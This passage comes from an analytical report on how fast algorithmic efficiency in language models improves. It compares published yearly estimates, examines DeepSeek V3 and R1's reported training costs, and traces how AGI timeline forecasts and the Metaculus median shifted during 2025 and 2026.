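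One critic objected that these results came mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. In the critic's view, their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Any later model that matched them would look efficient by comparison, even if the best developers had hardly improved.

Scher reran the analysis without these models. The weighted average fell from 57x to 44x, the median stayed at 16x, and the critic agreed that the original claim was wrong. The critic still considered the method unreliable, with some reason. The line for one capability level implied a gain of about 30,000x a year because it began with Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less compute. Developers had clearly not made that much algorithmic progress in a week.

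Scher's figures may also be too high for other reasons. Developers may tune newer models to do well on benchmarks. Newer models also more often reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use. And Scher had to leave out models with unknown training compute, such as OpenAI's o1. Including o1 would have put a model at Grok 3's level earlier, possibly with less compute, and made that line less steep.

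Scher's own overall estimate was 20x a year, lower than the weighted average, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. Scher forecast that by September 2026 a developer would need 20 times less compute to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, and the critic forecast about 13 times less. Both thought 3x was too low for catch-up progress.

Over longer periods, catch-up can look much slower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay revised in February 2026, compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000, while training nanochat seven years later cost about $73, a fall of about 600x. The essay attributes about 6x of this to cheaper hardware. The remaining 100x, spread over seven years, is a gain of only about 1.9x a year.

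One explanation is that a capability gets cheaper fastest soon after someone first reaches it. Mertens and colleagues' data are consistent with rapid catch-up in the early years. Among major developers, the compute needed for a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in a little over two years at most, or at least 6x a year. Including small developers, it fell about 8,000-fold. At the frontier, by contrast, the compute behind the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold, and Mertens and colleagues found that this growth was enough to explain the whole improvement in the top score. (They had to rely on rough outside estimates for the compute of some leading models.)

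### What prices add

Researchers can also get around the secrecy about training compute by measuring what it costs to use a model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell about 5x to 10x a year.

They then tried to isolate the part due to algorithms by looking only at open-weight models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so competition should keep their prices close to costs. The remaining gain was 3.2x a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science (90% interval 1.5x to 6.8x), and 3.3x a year on competition mathematics (1.4x to 7.9x).

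These figures cover only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. When all open-weight models are included, the gain on mathematics falls to 1.9x and the estimate for GPQA Diamond is 0.85x, which would mean efficiency got slightly worse. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were optimising for other things, such as speed. The price declines also varied with performance. Before any adjustment for hardware, the cost of achieving the highest scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31x a year, while the cost of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7x.

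The 3x from prices does not confirm the 3x from pretraining, because prices reflect the computation needed to run a model, and developers can reduce this by using more computation in training. For instance, they can train a small model for longer or distil it from a large one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation explains most of the fall in running costs, and that the two similar figures therefore describe quite different processes. The essay guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than 10x, or about 1.3x a year. This excludes better data, which most forecasts count as algorithmic progress.

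### How the estimates compare

The table converts the estimates to yearly multiples.

| Estimate | Yearly multiple | Interval or range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | 2.5x | 1.4x to 8x (95%) | Training compute for image classification |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x (95%) | Pretraining compute for predicting text, 2012–2023 |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5x | not given | Training compute, progress shared by all developers |
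| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.6x | 2x to 37x (95%) | Training compute for a given time horizon |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3.2x | 1.5x to 6.8x (90%) | Cost of running open-weight models on science questions |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6x | 2x to 50x (95%, across model families) | Training compute for a given score on a combined scale |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, fitted lines | 10x | 2x to 400x (range of results) | Catch-up on the same scale |
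| Scher, median line | 16x | 2x to 200x (80%, around an overall guess of 20x) | Catch-up, including some post-training gains |
| Scher, weighted average | 57x | as above | As above |
| Epoch AI, 2026 review | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) | A judgement about all training, including post-training |
| Tadepalli | 2.5x | 1.5x to 7.5x | A weighted average, half of it from running costs |

The intervals mostly overlap, but many understate the uncertainty because they are calculated as if the method were correct. Epoch AI's review gives a 95% interval of 1.5x to 64x for the 2024 estimate after an update to the data. The new upper limit is about ten times the original, although the central estimate stayed the same.

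Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and the 2025 papers, wrote this review for Epoch AI's newsletter, which publishes its authors' own views. Ho called Whitfill's criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the 2024 paper, but still thought progress of several times a year was likely because different approaches had all pointed to it. A simple comparison also implies a gain of 2x to 5x a year, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a standard knowledge test.

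Ho's best guess of 10x is higher than this partly because it includes post-training, which the older estimates leave out or cover poorly. Early reasoning models, for example, brought an efficiency gain of about 10x on some science and mathematics benchmarks. But developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to calculate a yearly trend. The best guess is a judgement, and Ho says it might change from day to day. It also draws on estimates of catch-up progress, so it may be too high for the frontier.

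Tadepalli's more recent average is much lower. Tadepalli wanted to know how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run, and so gave half the weight to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate from prices. The other half is split equally among the 2024 language-model estimate, the computer-vision estimate, and an estimate that counts only gains that don't depend on the scale of training. That last estimate is 1.09x a year, and without it the average would be about 3x. The average excludes Scher's figures and those from the 2025 benchmark paper.

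Other writers choose their range according to the question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describing what drives progress in leading models, gives 2x to 6x a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about governments losing the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3x to 60x. It warns that dangerous models will need so little compute that they can be trained on small, unmonitored clusters of chips, so including estimates of catch-up makes sense.

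The choice of rate can change a compute-based forecast by years. In the earlier example, with a gap of 6 orders of magnitude and training compute growing fourfold a year, closing the gap took 5.6 years at 3x. It takes about 9 years at the 1.1x implied by Whitfill's rough correction, 3.7 years at 10x, and 3.2 years at Scher's 20x. Using Scher's 20x here would be a mistake, because that would mean assuming that leaders improve as fast as their followers catch up.

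The statistical estimates of about 3x a year seem the best available guide to progress at the frontier, though none measures it directly and they may miss much of the gain from post-training. They are two to three times Cotra's yearly multiples. The case that her rate was about right depends on either accepting Whitfill's largest correction or counting only improvements to the core learning algorithm.

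## What did DeepSeek's cheap training runs show?

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a language model called V3 and put its training cost at about $5.6 million. In January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 that reasons at length before answering, and investors around the world sold technology shares. V3 was cheap to train, but not much cheaper than existing measurements of algorithmic progress implied, and the bigger surprise was how little outsiders had known about training costs.

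### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates V3's training cost by multiplying chip hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H800, a version of the H100 chip with slower connections between chips. The company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and finished the main run in under two months. DeepSeek first published a cost for R1 in September 2025, in a supplement to Guo, Yang and colleagues' *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

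| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3, extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3, post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| Training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1 | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5.870 million |

To make R1-Zero, an experimental first version of R1, Guo and colleagues gave V3's base model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it mainly for getting them right. This training used about $200,000 of chip time and raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so they trained R1 with extra examples and further rounds of reinforcement learning. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's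 chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that such gains were cheap because developers had only just begun to scale up this kind of training, so spending $1 million instead of $100,000 still made a huge difference.

In January 2025, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimated R1's added cost at about $1 million, more than three times the figure DeepSeek later gave. Epoch AI warned that one of its main inputs, the number of problems in each training step, was a guess based on DeepSeek's earlier work.

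When the real figure of $294,000 came out, some headlines, including CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, gave it as the whole cost. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that the $294,000 came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

Even the $6 million leaves out most of what DeepSeek spent. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* excludes earlier research and experiments, which would include any failed runs before the final one. DeepSeek says the final run never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint. The figure also excludes staff costs. According to *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, one of V3's main techniques alone took a team several months to develop. V3's post-training also used outputs from an early R1-type model, and the 5,000 hours in the table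 can hardly cover that model's training.

A rental price also doesn't reflect what it costs to own the chips. Amodei cites reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth about $1 billion. At the same price per chip, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost about $40 million to buy.

These omissions matter much less for a compute-based forecast than for estimating what it takes to build a company like DeepSeek. Forecasters normally count only the final run as training compute, whoever the developer is. Comparing DeepSeek's final run with another company's whole budget is therefore a mistake.

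### V3's training compute

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token therefore applies to the 37 billion:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI made the same calculation and found no sign that DeepSeek had understated its costs. The reported hours imply that the chips ran at only about 23% of their maximum speed, so Epoch AI thought it was harder to explain why V3 had cost so much. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict that a model like V3 would take about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Both checks show that the cost is believable for a model of this design trained on this much text. Outsiders can verify the model's size because DeepSeek published the model, but they have to rely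 on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of text.

OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 6.4 times as much as V3. V3 came out 21 months later, so if the two models were equally good, efficiency improved about 2.9x a year.

V3 was a better model than the original GPT-4. DeepSeek reports scores comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two 2024 models that had overtaken GPT-4. Training a model as good as V3 with GPT-4's methods would therefore have taken more compute than GPT-4 did, so 2.9x a year is a lower bound. If it would have taken three times as much, the rate was 5.4x a year.

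The bound depends on uncertain inputs, though. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-4 "low-precision", and a twofold error would change the rate from 2.9x to 1.9x or 4.3x. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 in 2022, well before releasing it. If about 27 months separated the two training runs, the rate would fall to 2.3x. The comparison with V3 also measures catch-up progress, so frontier progress may have been slower.

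Comparing V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B suggests a much larger gain, but it is much less informative because the Llama model was inefficient for its time, as Scher's critic argued. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta used 30.84 million hours on more powerful chips, 11 times DeepSeek's total, for comparable or worse performance. In FLOP, the gap is nearly 12-fold. Since Meta released its model only five months before V3, that gap would imply a gain of more than 300-fold a year. Epoch AI found that a smaller Meta model, Llama 3 70B, was also inefficient, taking about twice V3's compute and performing significantly worse.

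### Where the savings came from

Much of the saving came from a design called mixture-of-experts. Most of V3's parameters sit in small sub-networks, or experts, and in most layers each token passes through one shared expert and 8 of 256 others. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as much compute to train on the same text. It would probably have performed better, so the saving at equal capability was smaller.

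The drawback of this design is that chips must exchange a lot of data. Epoch AI calculated that just sending each token to its experts could have taken more than 11 days in the worst case, and that all the transfers together could have taken longer than the 55-day run. DeepSeek avoided much of this delay by doing arithmetic during the transfers and by favouring experts on nearby chips. It also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit, which roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can do each second.

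In a compute-based forecast, the savings from mixture-of-experts should count as algorithmic progress. Using 8-bit numbers and keeping the chips busy only make each FLOP cheaper, so those savings should count under FLOP per dollar, as they do in Cotra's and Davidson's models.

Comparing models by their dollar costs mixes differences in the amount of compute with differences in the cost of each unit of compute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training its foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, according to CTV News. If he meant GPT-4, V3 was at least 18 times cheaper to train but used only about six times less compute. The remaining factor of three or more reflects newer chips, 8-bit arithmetic and perhaps a different way of counting costs.

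Multi-head latent attention, the technique that SemiAnalysis singled out, compresses what the model stores about earlier text, which mainly makes the model cheaper to run. DeepSeek's own tests suggested that it also improved quality, though Epoch AI was unsure how far to trust them. DeepSeek had introduced the technique in mid-2024, in the previous version of its model, and Epoch AI attributes most of the ingredients of R1's success to gradual work during that year. Better training data may have helped too, but outsiders know less about that.

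### Amodei's claim that V3 was on trend

In late January 2025, Amodei argued that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He estimated that the cost of training a model of fixed quality falls about 4x a year, so a model as good as GPT-4o or his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have cost three to four times less by the time DeepSeek trained V3. He judged V3 to be worse than those models, by about as much as if it had been trained with half the compute, and so considered a cost about eight times lower "totally normal". He disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, and concluded that V3 was on trend at best.

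Amodei had two reasons to play down V3. His company competes with DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay to defend American restrictions on chip exports to China. If DeepSeek could do without large numbers of chips, those restrictions would look much less useful. Two of his inputs, the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the size of the quality gap, also depended on information or judgement that readers could not check.

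His estimate of 4x a year also includes more than algorithmic progress. He started from the 1.68x a year that Hernandez and Brown had found, guessed that progress had sped up, and noted that their figure left out hardware and how efficiently developers use it. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, hardware contributes about 1.3x a year. That leaves about 3x for everything else, in line with the statistical estimates for language models.

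The eightfold figure is also a little too high. It assumes a gap of about a year, but Amodei describes V3 as close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. Over that period, a trend of 4x per year lowers costs by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2. Doubling this for the difference in quality gives 4.5 to 6.3. If "a few" tens of millions means $20 million to $50 million, V3 was between 3.6 and 9 times cheaper than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it could have been slightly behind his trend or slightly ahead of it.

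Checking this in FLOP does not settle the matter. Epoch AI thinks Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took between 1 and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or 3 to 12 times as much as V3. After allowing for Amodei's factor of two in quality, that implies progress of about 1.8x to 13x a year. Epoch AI's central estimate, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would put V3 well ahead of a trend of 4x a year, but Epoch AI inferred it from Sonnet's benchmark scores, a method that tends to overstate the compute of unusually efficient models. When Epoch AI used this method on DeepSeek's previous model, V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high.

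Comparing V3 with GPT-4 is a better test, because it doesn't rely on Amodei's cost figures or his judgement of quality. If algorithmic efficiency improved 3x a year, the compute needed to match GPT-4 should have fallen 6.8-fold by the time V3 came out. V3 used 6.4 times less compute than GPT-4 but was also the better model, so it was probably somewhat ahead of a 3x trend. If matching V3 with GPT-4's methods would have taken 1.8 times GPT-4's compute, V3 was on a 4x trend, even without counting hardware improvements. Amodei was therefore roughly right that V3 was no break with the past, though he had an interest in saying so.

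### DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek's 2026 models show how much such estimates depend on which two models are compared. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models released that April. The smaller, V4-Flash, uses 13 billion parameters per token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. By the same formula, its training took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three-quarters of V3's compute. In DeepSeek's comparison, the V4-Flash base model scored higher on 17 of 24 benchmarks than the base model of V3.2, an updated model the same size as V3. It did worse on some others, including a coding test (56.8% against 63.9%).

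A saving of one quarter in 16 months is a gain of only about 1.2x a year. The true gain was larger, since V4-Flash did better overall, though mostly by a few percentage points. One likely reason for the small saving is that DeepSeek used extra training compute to make the model cheap to run. It trained V4-Flash on about 2,500 tokens for each active parameter, compared with 400 for V3.

The larger model, V4-Pro, took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3, and was much more capable. This fits Amodei's point that developers usually use efficiency gains to train better models rather than to spend less.

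In September 2026, DeepSeek released another small model. By the figures in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), training it took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half as much as V4-Pro. DeepSeek calls the model's performance "fully on par" with its predecessors. If so, the compute needed for that performance fell 2.2-fold in five months, a rate of about 7-fold a year.

That description is generous, since V4-Pro still scored higher on 12 of the 16 text benchmarks in DeepSeek's comparison. It got 55.2% on a test of factual recall, while V4.1-Flash got 42.3%. V4.1-Flash did better on a broad knowledge test, on two coding tests and at predicting DeepSeek's own internal documents. DeepSeek credits much of the improvement to better training data.

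### What came as a surprise

V3's efficiency should have surprised only people who still expected algorithms to improve as slowly as Cotra had assumed. At her faster rate of 1.41x a year, matching GPT-4 in December 2024 would have taken about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3.5 times what V3 used. But Ho and colleagues had already published an estimate of 2.7x a year, which is broadly consistent with V3.

Who developed the model was more surprising than the fall in costs. Amodei wrote that a Chinese company had never before been the first to demonstrate the expected fall. Even so, Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek remained about six months behind the leading American developers in efficiency.

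Above all, the runs showed that people outside the leading companies did not know what training cost. On 26 December 2024, the software developer Simon Willison's *DeepSeek v3* picked out the $5.6 million training cost as the most interesting detail of DeepSeek's report and noted the 11-fold gap with Llama 3.1 405B. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% a month later, after the release of R1, whose extra training added only about 5% to the cost.

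American developers had published very little to put the figure in context. Willison had not seen Amodei's details about Claude 3.5 Sonnet anywhere before. One commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a post on the forum LessWrong, could not see how Nvidia's projected revenue could be so large if models close to the best cost only $10 million to $100 million to train. Part of the answer is that final training runs are a small share of what developers spend. SemiAnalysis pointed out that Anthropic would not have needed to raise billions of dollars if Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training run had been its main expense.

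R1's price probably added to the confusion. DeepSeek charged $2.20 for a million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, a model with similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI thought most of this difference came from OpenAI's profit margin. Anyone who assumed the prices reflected costs would have concluded that DeepSeek was 27 times as efficient.

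## Which forecasts moved after DeepSeek, and which did not?

Many forecasters changed their dates for advanced AI during 2025, but hardly any gave DeepSeek as the reason; the clearest exception is a personal blog. Amodei considered what DeepSeek meant for his forecast and left it unchanged. The median date on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, moved later over the year, although cheaper training should have made it earlier.

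DeepSeek's effect is hard to isolate because other major AI announcements came at around the same time. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and announced the stronger o3 in December. R1 followed in January 2025, in the same week that OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Anyone who moved their forecast to an earlier date that February could have been reacting to any of these. R1 was also a reasoning model, so people may have been impressed by its reasoning rather than its low cost.

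*The Game Board has been Flipped*, a forum post from 28 January 2025, the day after Nvidia's shares fell, lists DeepSeek, o1, Stargate and the move towards earlier forecast dates as separate developments. It supports the last with statements from company leaders and o3's score of 25% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. The post also reports that Cotra now expected 99% of fully remote jobs to be automated in roughly six to eight years, at least five years sooner than her 2023 estimate, but gives no reason for the change. Its discussion of DeepSeek covers China, open models and the value of compute, but offers no new date.

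### Forecasters who responded to DeepSeek

Amodei expected that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that DeepSeek's releases did not change this because they were roughly on a cost curve that "has always been factored into these calculations". His company's official forecast did not change either. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*.

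Amodei is right that a forecast should not move when costs fall fourfold in a year if it already assumed they would. But his essay contains no calculation that derives a date from the cost curve, so readers have to take his word that the curve was part of his forecast.

The personal blog *The Scaling Exponent Hypothesis* used the same essay to argue for a much earlier date. Its author was struck by how little Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost to train and concluded that forecasters had always underestimated algorithmic progress. To correct for this, the author moved Amodei's date earlier and gave a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2025. The author calls the post "rough speculation on little data". If Amodei's dates already included falling costs, the correction counts some of the same progress twice. It would make sense only if costs were falling faster than Amodei had assumed, and V3 was not clear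 evidence of that.

Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* called R1 "a weird update" because AI had for years been a story of ever-increasing scale, and now a company with perhaps 100 to 150 engineers had come close to o1. Crox's rerun of the Takeoff Speeds model in February 2025 gave an earlier date, but mainly because of tests of how much AI research current models could do and Epoch AI's data on compute and algorithms.

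### The Metaculus median

The longest public record comes from Metaculus. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked when someone would announce an AI system that met four conditions, one involving robotics. 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit, reports that the median answer moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later.

Saved copies of the question broadly confirm this, but they also show that the median fell before it rose. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, an online guide, gives a figure for July 2025. The Metaculus page for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a companion question with easier conditions, also displays the main question's median. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives a figure for February 2026.

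| Date | Median | 25% to 75% range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 | Metaculus, 1,437 forecasters |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | not given | 80,000 Hours |
| About early 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | Metaculus, 1,499 forecasters |
| July 2025 | 2033 | not given | *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* |
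| About the third quarter of 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | not given | Barnett's question |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | not given | 80,000 Hours |
| February 2026 | 2033 | 25% by 2029 | 80,000 Hours |
| December 2026 | April 2030 | not given | Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters |

(The dates marked "about" are estimates, based mainly on how many people had made a forecast by then.)

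The early drop in the median may have been a response to DeepSeek, but the timing isn't precise enough to tell. *The Game Board has been Flipped* put the median at roughly 2030 about a week after R1's release, and added that prediction markets had not moved dramatically in recent months. Some of the drop therefore probably came before R1, when o3 was the main news.

The Metaculus median had already risen to 2033 by July 2025, and it moved by less than a year between then and November. That timing doesn't quite fit the usual account either. 80,000 Hours places the swing towards later dates in the second half of 2025, and many people connect it with GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. Some of the rise may also reflect a change in who was forecasting, since about 300 people joined between the early 2025 copy and the later ones.

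By December 2026 the median forecast had returned to April 2030, within two weeks of its value in early 2025. That date was now a little over three years away instead of five.

Metaculus doesn't record why each person changed their forecast, so nobody can tell how much each cause contributed to these movements. The robotics condition makes the median an even poorer measure of DeepSeek's effect, because a cheaper language model is weak evidence of when robots will be good enough.

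### Why other forecasts moved

80,000 Hours doesn't mention DeepSeek in its explanation of the year's swings. It attributes the early optimism to o1 and o3, which could suddenly do many things earlier models had failed at. People in the industry hoped that training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding, would also make models better at messier work. As 2025 went on, they saw that it mostly hadn't, and that a model excellent at mathematics still could not reliably book a flight.

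Reasoning models also disappointed on cost. They did better partly because they had more time to think, and developers pay for that time with every question. 80,000 Hours relies on an estimate by the researcher Toby Ord that longer thinking accounted for more than two-thirds of the improvement. Companies could afford to go from almost no thinking time to about a minute, but the world does not have enough chips to give every ordinary question 10 or 100 minutes. Ord also estimated that reinforcement learning might use compute only a millionth as efficiently as learning to predict text.

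This makes R1 look less important for forecasting than it did in January. Its extra training was cheap, but by the end of the year forecasters worried about how expensive the next large gains from the same kind of training would be.

Algorithmic progress entered this debate through the cost of running models. In a February 2026 update, 80,000 Hours cited Epoch AI's reply to Ord, which pointed out that the cost of reaching a given capability falls 5x to 10x a year. In late 2024, for example, OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question to pass ARC-AGI-1, a difficult reasoning benchmark. A year later it matched that performance for $11 per question. Epoch AI also thought the data behind Ord's one-millionth figure was thin. The update reports that experts were by then returning to earlier dates, after new models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved much more useful for programming.

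At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. In August, he lowered these to 15% and 45% in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

Greenblatt had thought it plausible that scaling up reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress in 2025, perhaps a time horizon of eight hours by August on software tasks set by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, but it didn't. Time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, against a historical average of about 210, but much of the speed-up might have been a one-time jump when o3 came out. He expected them to double about every 170 days from then on. For a 2029 date to be likely, he thought models would need to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start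 of 2028, which would require a doubling every 96 days. He gave that a chance of about 25%.

This reasoning does not depend on the cost of training V3. Greenblatt suspected that GPT-5's pretrained model was not much better than its predecessors', and took this as a sign that OpenAI was getting weaker returns from pretraining than from reinforcement learning. If so, V3's savings came in pretraining, the stage that was becoming less important.

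One group did revise its forecast because of algorithmic progress, and moved it later. The authors of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, now work as AI Futures. Marketing AI Institute's *Moving Back the Timeline for AGI. Here’s Why* reports that one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved to about 2030 because progress seemed slower than predicted. 80,000 Hours adds a more technical reason. Their first model had missed the fact that improvements to AI get harder to find, and including it moved their dates back by one to two years. (The scenario was never quite their forecast. Even when they published it, they expected its superhuman programmer to arrive about a year and a half later than in the story.)

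In his June 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast post on AI timelines, Dwarkesh Patel treated continual learning, the ability to keep getting better at a job through experience, as the main obstacle. Cheaper training would not by itself give models that ability.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026–2027 | 2026–2027 (January 2025) | Falling costs already included |
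| *The Scaling Exponent Hypothesis* | AGI | Amodei's 2026–2027, as a starting point | 60% by the end of 2025 | Forecasters had underestimated algorithmic progress |
| Cotra | 99% of fully remote jobs automated | At least five years later (2023) | About 2031–2033 (January 2025) | None reported |
| Metaculus median | First general AI system | January 2032 (about December 2024) | October 2033 (October 2025) | None recorded |
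| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 (January 2025) | 15% by 2029, 45% by 2033 (August 2025) | No unusually fast progress in 2025 |
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2027, in the scenario | About 2030 (late 2025) | Slower progress than predicted |

Only the blog's date can be attributed to training cost, and its author was reacting at least partly to what Claude had cost to train. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo gave other reasons. Training cost may have influenced Cotra and the Metaculus forecasters, but there is no good evidence that it did.

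### AGI sooner, or less need for compute?

People drew opposite conclusions from DeepSeek's low costs. Some reasoned that if a given capability takes less compute, the chips companies already plan to buy should produce more capable models, and AGI should come sooner. Others reasoned that if companies can do the same work with fewer chips, they may not need to buy as many. Investors who sold Nvidia's shares seem to have reasoned this way.

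A compute-based forecast can support either conclusion, depending on how much developers cut their spending as algorithms improve. In the earlier example, training compute grew fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so closing a gap of 6 orders of magnitude took about 5.6 years. If developers instead used all their efficiency gains to save money, training compute would grow by only a third each year. Effective compute would then grow fourfold a year, the same rate as without better algorithms, and closing the gap would take 10 years.

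Epoch AI argued in early 2025 that AI companies would spend more on compute. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had already made a similar argument, citing the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource leads people to consume more of it. Epoch AI thought the comparison was misleading. Economists dispute whether the paradox holds in modern energy markets, where efficiency usually reduces consumption, and the effect varies by market. More efficient irrigation and plumbing have often increased total water use, while more efficient cars have mostly just saved fuel.

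What matters, on Epoch AI's account, is how readily buyers replace other things with AI as it gets cheaper. If they do so readily enough, they spend a larger share of their money on it. There are two ways this could happen:

- Better algorithms raise the performance that a developer can expect from a training run of any given size, so very large runs become more worthwhile.
- Cheaper and better AI can take over more work from people, so customers buy much more of it.

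Epoch AI expects multi-head latent attention and the other main innovations in DeepSeek-V3 to improve models even at scales nobody has tried yet. Distillation, by contrast, mostly lets more developers match capabilities that someone else has already achieved.

The evidence is mainly historical. Over the deep learning era, the compute needed for a given level of pretraining performance fell about threefold a year, while spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold. Epoch AI is right that this flatly contradicts the idea that better algorithms always reduce spending, but it doesn't show that better algorithms caused the increase. Spending might have risen just as much without them, because investors had seen what larger models could do.

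Epoch AI also describes a case in which it would be wrong. Spending on computers in general rose to about 1% of American GDP by 2000 as prices fell, then declined after the dot-com crash. Once most people had the computers they wanted, further price cuts mainly saved them money. The same could happen to AI if progress stopped at roughly the level of today's chatbots. But if AI could replace human workers, businesses might eventually spend as much on compute as they now spend on wages. Wages are about 60% of American GDP and computing hardware about 0.6%, so that would be a hundredfold increase.

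The argument is partly circular when used in a forecast, because whether cheaper training increases spending depends on whether investors expect AI to become far more capable, which is close to what the forecaster is trying to find out. Still, Epoch AI's view seems more plausible than the investors' for the next few years. Amodei likewise expected American companies to adopt DeepSeek's methods and keep spending billions, and *The Game Board has been Flipped* noted that DeepSeek itself had named compute as a constraint.

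A commenter on that post suggested that DeepSeek could delay AGI in a different way, because cheap copies of leading models might discourage investment. Similarly, a drug company would have little reason to develop new drugs if a rival could copy them and give them away. This argument concerns the profits from being first, so it could hold even if compute remained as valuable as ever.

### How much should one result move a forecast?

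A simple Bayesian calculation shows why Amodei could reasonably keep his forecast date. The forecaster starts with an estimate of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress and its uncertainty, then combines that estimate with the new observation, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. The calculation is easier with logarithms because the rates multiply.

Suppose the forecaster's estimate is 3x a year, which is 0.48 on a log₁₀ scale, with a standard deviation of 0.15. This means a roughly two-thirds chance that the true rate is between 2.1x and 4.3x. If all the errors follow a normal distribution, the updated estimate is:

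new estimate = old estimate + w × (observation − old estimate)

w = 0.15² ÷ (0.15² + error²)

If the observation has an error of 0.2, then w = 0.36 and the estimate moves 36% of the way towards the new result. An error of 0.2 is reasonable because, in the comparison between V3 and GPT-4, a twofold error in GPT-4's training compute changes the yearly rate by about 0.17 on this scale.

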